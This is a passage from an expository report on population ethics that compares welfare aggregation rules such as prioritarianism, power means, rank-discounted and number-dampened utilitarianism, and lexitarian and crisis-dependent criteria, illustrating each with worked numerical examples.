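This rule satisfies all the other conditions and still lets many poor people's gains outweigh one poor person's loss. However, the tyranny of non-aggregation remains between people below the line and people above it. If the line is 20, raising one person from 19 to 19.01 would justify reducing everyone else from 90 to 20. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this is controversial and do not endorse the rule.

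### Making the weights depend on population size

Another option is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and Tungodden give the example of the "geometric Gini", which gives the best-off person's welfare a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, then 4, 8 and so on down to the worst-off. The worst-off person's weight is larger than all the others combined, so a gain at the bottom outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others. But the weight is finite, so large gains higher up can outweigh a small enough loss at the bottom.

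| Societies compared | Scores | Better society |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) and (3, 10) | 15 and 16 | (3, 10) |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 10, 10) | 75 and 66 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |

Doubling both populations reverses the ranking, because each person at the top then counts for less relative to those at the bottom. Asheim and Zuber are willing to give up replication invariance, but they point out that judging a policy then requires knowing about people it does not affect. They also concede that under rules like this, a slight gain to one badly-off person can outweigh large losses to many others if enough people have welfare levels in between.

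Sakamoto shows how bad this can get even if the weights fall only about 1% from one person to the next. If we add up the square roots of welfare with these weights, a society with a million people at 100 ranks above a society with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300, so sparing one person a 10-point loss outweighs a 200-point gain for each of 999,000 others.

Sakamoto's alternative combines a poverty line, θ, with the average:

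w × (the sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below the line) + (1 − w) × (the average of everyone's welfare)

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the line is at 20, w is 0.1 and there are a million people. If one poor person gains 10 points and stays below the line, the score rises by 1. If everyone else is above the line and loses 1 point, the score falls by 0.9. The poor person's gain therefore outweighs everyone else's losses, and it would in a larger population too. But if the poor person loses 1 point and half the population gains 10 points each, the loss lowers the score by 0.1 and the gains raise it by 4.5, so the score rises overall.

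This is a much better compromise than the geometric Gini, but it depends on the *share* of people who gain rather than their number. Suppose a poor person loses 1 point and 1,000 people above the line gain 50 each. In a town of 10,000 people this is an improvement, since the gains add 4.5 to the score. In a country of 100 million they add only 0.00045, so the same change makes things worse, even though only the number of unaffected people is different. Sakamoto proves that some result of this kind is unavoidable, because no transitive ranking can satisfy weak Pareto and minimal non-aggregation and also let large gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss in every larger population. The proof does not use replication invariance, which is another reason to suspect minimal non-aggregation rather than replication invariance.

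Sakamoto also admits that the rule can sacrifice one person for large gains to everyone else. He calls his example Omelas, after Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With the line at 0 and w at 0.2, a society with one person at −100 and 100 million at 200 scores 140, while a society with one person at 0 and the rest at 100 scores 80. He suggests replacing the average with one in which each extra unit of welfare counts for less than the last and the total value of a life has a ceiling. Large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

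## Criteria that lie between the four

Sakamoto's rule mixes the average with concern for people below a poverty line, and the weight w sets the balance between them. Many other rules have a similar setting. When the setting is at an extreme, such a rule matches one of the four criteria, and in between it gives a compromise.

### Power means

A power mean raises everyone's welfare level to some power p, averages the results and then undoes the power:

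((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p rises, the mean moves towards the highest level in the society, and as p falls, it moves towards the lowest. The formula is undefined when p is 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of all n people's levels) takes its place. The table shows the results for the three four-person societies from the start of this report.

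| p | X = (5, 5, 5, 5) | Y = (4, 4, 4, 9) | Z = (1, 1, 1, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling without limit (maximin) | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| −10 | **5** | 4.12 | 1.03 |
| −1 | **5** | 4.65 | 1.30 |
| 0 | **5** | 4.90 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 5 | **5.06** | 2.95 |
| 1 (average) | 5 | **5.25** | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.68 | **7.55** |
| 10 | 5 | 7.84 | **13.06** |
| Rising without limit (maximum) | 5 | 9 | **15** |

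X ranks first when p is below about 0.32, Y when p is between there and about 1.25, and Z when p is higher. So someone who thinks X is better than Y doesn't need a criterion close to maximin, because setting p to 0.3 is enough.

For any two societies of the same size, a low enough p also breaks ties as leximin does, because equal levels at the bottom cancel out. When p is −3, for example, (2, 6, 6) ranks above (2, 5, 9), as it does under leximin.

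In a fixed population, every finite p gives a ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity. If p is below 1, the ranking also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. If p is above 1, it counts a transfer from a worse-off to a better-off person as an improvement. However, the ranking can depend on where zero is set. As the example with square roots showed, adding the same amount to every level can reverse it. Many of these means also make no sense for lives below zero.

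### Weighting positions

Another way to move between the criteria is to weight each *position*, from worst-off to best-off, and add up the weighted levels.

| Weights, from worst-off to best-off | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (maximin) | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | **5** | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 each (average) | 5 | **5.25** | 4.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 5 | 6 | **6.6** |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (maximum) | 5 | 9 | **15** |

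If the weights are all positive and fall from the worst-off position to the best-off, the rule belongs to the generalised Gini family. These rules satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, strong Pareto and continuity. Unlike power means, they give the same ranking wherever we put the zero, as long as the population is fixed.

They fail separability, though, because a person's weight depends on how well off everyone else is, as in Sakamoto's example, where the worst-off person gets a weight of 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Temkin thinks this dependence is a virtue. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He thinks they should accept a larger personal sacrifice to do it if the planet's inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though the inhabitants' lives and the benefit to them are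 the same in both cases. One reply is that the travellers should accept the same sacrifice in both cases, and only regret in the second that the asteroid can't reach somebody who needs it more. This explains why the cases feel different without making the value of a benefit depend on how well off strangers are.

In 2017, Lara Buchak used the veil of ignorance to argue for Gini rules. Like Harsanyi, she gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person. But she thinks the chooser should be cautious and give the worse possibilities more weight than their probability alone would, which leads to weights that are largest for the worst off and fall as rank rises. The argument will appeal to people who like Harsanyi's veil but not his conclusion. Like his argument, though, it faces the objection that a rule for gambling may be the wrong model of fairness.

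### Priority without absolute priority

Prioritarians add up welfare after transforming it:

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always rises, but less and less steeply, so an extra point adds less to the sum when it goes to someone who is already better off. The square root is one such function. When all levels are positive and the population is fixed, every power mean with a finite p below 1 ranks societies the same way as some prioritarian sum.

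Derek Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one sick child can move to the city, where the sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit put the healthy child's level at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The total is higher in the suburb, 34 to 30. Parfit thought one could favour the city without caring about equality as such, because benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

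Only a rule that gives strong priority to the worse off favours the city. Adding up square roots still favours the suburb, 8 to 7.63, and so does adding up logarithms. Adding up negative reciprocals (−1/u), which gives more priority to the worse off, favours the city, by −0.150 to −0.151. Prioritarianism is a family of rules with no agreed way of choosing among them, and a moderate one does not give the answer that Parfit's example was meant to make attractive.

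One argument for prioritarianism is that it explains concern for the badly off while avoiding what Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that reduces the rich to the level of the poor must be an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. Prioritarians don't hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they see nothing good in such a disaster.

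There is also a formal argument for prioritarianism. Prioritarian sums satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, continuity and Pigou–Dalton. For a fixed population, they are the only complete and transitive rankings based on people's welfare that satisfy all five, so the total, the maximum, maximin and leximin each fail at least one. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the five conditions and thinks the zero point is more than a convention.

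In 2009, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected to prioritarianism with a case about risk to one person, whom the encyclopedia calls Anandi. She will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which.

| Treatment | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected level | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **2.32** |
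| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | **6** | 2.29 |

Anandi's expected welfare is higher with the second treatment and nobody else is affected, yet a prioritarian who maximises the expected sum prefers the first. Some prioritarians reply that their principle only settles conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply here. Others calculate each person's expected level first and then transform it, which gives the right answer for Anandi. But this version treats a coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80) as just as good as a certain (50, 50), although prioritarians think either result of the toss is worse than (50, 50).

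The more familiar objection is that tiny gains to enough people can still outweigh a large loss to one person. Suppose a person at 1 falls to 0 so that some people at 100 can each rise to 100.01. Under the total, the change is an improvement if more than 100 people gain. If we sum square roots instead, at least 2,001 people must gain. A steeper function would raise the number further, but some number is always enough, so a prioritarian sum is still subject to the tyranny of aggregation. Anyone who thinks Jones should be rescued in Scanlon's example, however many people are watching the match, needs a different theory.

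When population size varies, prioritarianism also makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. With square roots, about 316 billion people at 0.1 are enough to outweigh ten billion at 100, even though their total welfare is only about 3% as large. The encyclopedia calls this the Super-repugnant Conclusion. The bend in g that causes it looks better below zero. If g keeps bending there, adding a person at −10 does more harm than adding a person at 10 does good, which fits the common view that preventing miserable lives matters more than creating happy ones.

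### The Monstrous Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion involves too many people with too little welfare. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa examines the opposite conclusion, that one person who is happy enough would be better than any given population, even a hundred billion people, however good their lives are.

This case resembles Nozick's utility monster, where one could object that the monster takes other people's resources or that the result is unequal. Here nobody loses anything, and a population of one contains no inequality. If the conclusion still seems wrong, those objections can't be the whole explanation.

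If welfare has no upper limit, the total and the average both imply that a single life with enough welfare can be better than any given population. Critical-level utilitarianism implies this too, for the same reason that it leads to Subramanian's "Despotism of the Best-Off". Parfit's doubt about whether we can imagine a utility monster also applies here, but Stroppa answers it with Parfit's own reply about large numbers. We can understand the claim that no amount of welfare in one life would be enough without picturing any particular amount.

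Stroppa's remedy is asymptotic prioritarianism, in which g(u) approaches a ceiling as u rises. Subramanian's formula does this when r is −1. For levels of zero and above, one such function is g(u) = u / (u + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Enough good lives then outweigh any utility monster, however well off it is.

A drawback of the ceiling is that a small gain to one person can outweigh any gain, however large, to someone much better off. Raising someone from 10 to 11 adds 1/42 to the sum. A person already at 410 has only 1/42 left before the ceiling, so no gain to that person could matter as much. Stroppa calls this the Absolute Priority Condition and admits that it is counterintuitive, but argues that prioritarians have already accepted most of it. If a benefit to a worse-off person always outweighs a 1% larger benefit to somebody sufficiently better off, then repeating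 the comparison 463 times, moving to someone better off each time, shows that the original benefit outweighs one a hundred times as large. Further repetition extends the result to any multiple.

Some condition of this kind is also unavoidable. Suppose a population is so miserable that a certain monster is better than it, and its members' lives improve in small steps until no monster is better. If there are finitely many steps, at least one of them must count for as much as any possible gain to the monster.

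This makes the drawback hard to avoid if welfare is unlimited. If welfare has a limit, even the total does not lead to the Monstrous Conclusion, and the ceiling on g is less necessary. Stroppa reasonably assumes no limit so that the theory covers every case, but this means the problem arises only for lives quite unlike any we know.

A ceiling on the value of each life does not stop billions of lives barely worth living from adding up to a large total. Stroppa therefore suggests combining the ceiling with either a critical level, which brings back the Sadistic Conclusion, or a rule that also limits the value of having more people.

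### Making extra people count for less

In the 1980s, Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed rules that behave like the total when few people exist and like the average when many do. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, give the general form, called number-dampened utilitarianism:

f(n) × the average

One rule between the total and the average multiplies average well-being by a weight f(n) that never falls as the population n grows. The rule is the total if f(n) is n, and the average if f(n) is constant. The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f has an upper bound.

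Suppose a society's score is its average welfare multiplied by f(n) = 1,000n / (n + 1,000), where n is its population. f(n) is close to n for small populations and never reaches 1,000. Of the four societies compared at the start, D (100 people at 40) comes first with 3,636, and B (1,000 people at 6) comes second with 3,000. B ranked first by total, and A, with its ten mostly excellent lives, ranked first by average. A population at 0.1 scores less than 100 however large it is, while ten billion people at 100 score almost 100,000.

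With this f, the rule gives the same ranking as averaging everyone's welfare after adding 1,000 imaginary people at zero. Adding a person without affecting anyone else is therefore an improvement only if that person's welfare is above this average.

| Existing population | A newcomer improves the society if their level is above |
|---|---|
| 10 people at 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 people at 50 | 25 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 49.95 |

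Adding almost any life worth living raises the score of a small society, but in a large one the new life has to match the existing average. All the problems of the average then return, including that the value of a new life depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. If 1,000 people are at 50, adding one person at −10 lowers the score from 25,000 to about 24,983, but adding 1,000 people at 10 lowers it to 20,000, so adding the one bad life ranks as better than adding 1,000 lives worth living.

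Bossert and colleagues prove that a different f would not help. Their theorem covers every rule that compares perfectly equal societies by multiplying a weight for population size, which never falls as the population grows, by how far people's well-being is above some fixed level. The theorem also requires that any fixed group's influence on the ranking fades as more people join at one level. Every such rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism and a version that uses the median instead of the average are both among these rules.

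Theodore Sider described a rule in 1991 that escapes the theorem. It lists the good lives from best to worst and gives each a smaller weight than the one before, so with a factor of 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. It treats bad lives separately, starting with the worst. Adding a good life then never makes things worse, and lives that are barely good add little value, however many there are. But the rule favours the rich, giving (10, 0) a score of 10 and (5, 5) a score of 9.5. Sider did not accept it, because of what it implies for distributive justice.

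### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2012), in *Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion*, reverse Sider's order and give the *worst-off* person the largest weight. In the simplest version of their rule, a society's score is

β × (u₍₁₎ − c) + β² × (u₍₂₎ − c) + … + βⁿ × (u₍ₙ₎ − c)

where β is between 0 and 1 and c is a reference level of zero or more. As β approaches 1, the ranking approaches critical-level utilitarianism, and as β approaches 0, it approaches a form of leximin.

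If β is 0.9 and c is 0, the weights add up to at most 9, so people at 0.1 are worth at most 0.9 in total, however many there are. Ten people at 100 are worth about 586. The criterion therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by a wide margin, even without a critical level above zero.

The rule keeps part of separability, because we can ignore unaffected people if they are worse off than everyone else in both societies. So we needn't study the ancient Egyptians if they all had worse lives than anyone our choice affects, but we have to if some of them had better lives than some of those people.

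It also shares problems with the average. One person at 100 scores 90. Adding a second person at 5 lowers the score to 85.5, because the newcomer gets the largest weight and the happier person gets the next largest. Adding ten people at 0.1 lowers it to about 32, while adding one person at −0.1 lowers it only to about 81. This is the Sadistic Conclusion again, although the theorem of Bossert and colleagues doesn't apply, since a few very badly-off people keep their influence however many others exist.

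Asheim and Zuber point out that the rule satisfies Arrhenius's weaker condition, Weak Non-Sadism, if there is a limit to how good a life can be. If that limit is 100, adding ten people at −54 is never better than adding any number of good lives. This helps, but it excludes only the most extreme cases.

Large populations are a bigger worry, because when β is 0.9 the fifty worst-off people receive about 99.5% of the total weight, whether the society has a thousand members or eight billion.

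As with the geometric Gini, copying everyone in a society shifts the weight towards the worst off. Asheim and Zuber prove that, with enough copies, the ranking of any two societies matches the ranking given by their form of leximin.

| Rule | Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion | Avoids the Sadistic Conclusion | Adding good lives never makes things worse | Separability | Pigou–Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
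| Prioritarian sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number-dampened, with a ceiling | Yes | No | No | No | Weak version only |
| Sider's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank-discounted sum | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

### Avoiding both conclusions

Sider's rule avoids both conclusions but sacrifices equality. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, shows that this sacrifice is unnecessary by constructing a ranking that avoids both and also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and the weak version of Pigou–Dalton. A society's score has two parts. One rises with total welfare but has a ceiling, and the other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which counts as zero if anyone's is zero or below.

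Suppose the first part is 10T / (T + 1,000) for a positive total T, so it never reaches 10. A trillion people with a welfare of 100 each score about 110. People with a welfare of 0.1 each score below 10.1, however many there are, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The Sadistic Conclusion does not follow because adding good lives raises the first part, while adding bad lives lowers it and removes the second part.

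Adding one person at exactly zero to the trillion drops the geometric mean to zero and the score from 110 to just under 10. The rule then ranks this population below a single person living alone at 10, who scores 10.1. Sakamoto calls the trillion a "galactic utopia" and finds it unacceptable that one neutral life could ruin it. The rule is continuous only in a technical sense, since a newcomer even a millionth of a point above zero would leave the geometric mean almost unchanged.

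Sakamoto also proves that this fragility follows from general conditions rather than the particular formula. Suppose large enough gains to everyone else can make up for adding one neutral life, and that for ten people at 100, raising them all to 200 is enough. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one slightly good life must never be worse than adding a million slightly bad ones, and adding a million slightly good lives must never be worse than adding one slightly bad one. As all these lives approach zero, continuity implies that adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding a million. Ten people at 200 plus a million neutral people are therefore at least as good as the original ten at 100. Sharing the 2,000 points equally gives everyone about 0.002 and, on a minimal view of equality, makes things no worse. So a million people at slightly more than 0.002 are better than ten at 100,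 and the same steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion in general.

Giving up continuity allows a different rule, which first compares the sums for people at or below zero and uses the lives above zero only to break ties. Under that rule, adding one person slightly below zero makes any society worse, no matter how much everyone else gains. Sakamoto accepts neither rule. He thinks the serious options are to keep separability and accept that enough lives just above a critical level outweigh any society, or to give up separability and use weights that depend on rank.

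### Needs before wants

The rules so far treat all welfare as one kind of thing. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, sort it into classes. Their "lexitarian" rule first compares societies by adding up how well each meets its members' most basic needs. It moves on to the next class only if those sums are equal.

One of their examples has two classes, food and space trips. A policy that leaves fewer people hungry than another is better, even if the other would send millions of people into space. Within the food class, though, the rule compares totals. They object to maximin because it would forbid cutting the poorest person's rice from 400 grams a day to 390, however much food this provided for millions of others. Under the lexitarian rule, enough food for others would justify the cut.

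They derive the rule from four axioms about "positions", such as having enough to eat, and how many people occupy each.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The ranking is complete and transitive |
| Union | Adding the same group of people to both societies does not change which is better |
| Monotonicity | Any society is at least as good as an empty one |
| Restricted Archimedeanity | Among positions that can be traded off against each other, enough repetitions of a small advantage outweigh any large one |

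The planner's own judgements determine the classes. To decide whether education belongs with food, the planner asks whether some number of children losing their schooling would be worse than one child going hungry. If there is no such number, food belongs in a higher class. Rusonik and colleagues hope that societies can agree on a list of needs even when they disagree about policy. They focus on needs partly because we can predict that people in 200 years will need food and shelter, but not what music they will like.

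Unlike Nebel's approach, which left gaps in the ranking between important and trivial goods, the rule ranks every pair of societies, so the slightest advantage in a higher class outweighs everything below it. Governments do not behave this way. They fund state operas with money that could have bought more food or medicine. Rusonik and colleagues answer that we can measure only roughly how well needs are met, so a government may fund the opera with sums too small to make a noticeable difference to hunger. But treating small differences as ties can make a ranking circular, as it did for leximin, and many unnoticeable cuts add up to a noticeable one.

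Population size causes a further problem. If food comes first and each fed person adds the same positive amount, ten billion and one people who have only food rank above ten billion who have food and everything else they could want. This result is far more extreme than the total gives. A planner could avoid it by classifying whole lives instead of separate needs and putting excellent lives in the top class. A single excellent life would then rank above any number of decent ones. The axioms allow either choice, so whoever draws up the classes decides whether many moderate lives are better than a few excellent ones.

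### Changing the rule in an emergency

Hospitals usually treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster many switch to treating those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for example, made saving the most lives the primary goal if ventilators ran short. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* presents a criterion that shifts automatically in this way, towards the average when things go badly and towards maximin when they go well.

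The obvious method, setting a threshold, can contradict itself. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.2 and 0.6, and it multiplies either chance by 1.5. We maximise the average in a crisis, when society's welfare is below 0.4, and use maximin otherwise. If we treat this as a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the average is 0.55, which is too high for a crisis. If we treat it as normal, the weaker patient gets it and the lowest chance is 0.3, which is low enough to count as a crisis.

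The paper avoids this by letting the balance depend on the very score that the rule produces. In its simplest version, the score v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × the average + v × the lowest level

and solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

Suppose there are ten patients with the same chances as before, four of them weak and six strong.

| Ventilators | Score if strong patients come first | Score if weak patients come first |
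|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.385** | 0.365 |
| 5 | **0.424** | 0.421 |
| 7 | 0.441 | **0.449** |

With two ventilators, at least two weak patients must go without one, so the lowest chance stays at 0.2 and we choose by the average. With five, we could treat all the weak patients, but the others would still lose too much. With seven, it is better to help the weak first.

The criterion's main axiom is that if an unequal distribution is better than an equal one, it stays better when everyone's level falls in proportion. The idea is that inequality is acceptable when it is needed for survival but not when it only adds comfort. One could equally take the opposite view, that the worst-off need the most protection when times are hard, and the paper works out that criterion too. It notes that governments have sometimes responded to crises by shifting education spending towards vulnerable students. Both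 views are compatible with the mathematics, which doesn't favour either.

With this formula, the criterion satisfies strong Pareto and continuity as long as somebody's chance of survival is below 1. It violates separability, because whether a ventilator should go to a weak or a strong patient can depend on patients whose treatment is already settled. The choice between the same two patients could therefore change depending on whether "society" means the hospital or the whole country. A patient's chance of surviving an illness also differs from their welfare over a lifetime. A patient with a poor chance may have had eighty good years, in which case leximin applied to whole lives might favour the stronger patient even when ventilators are plentiful.
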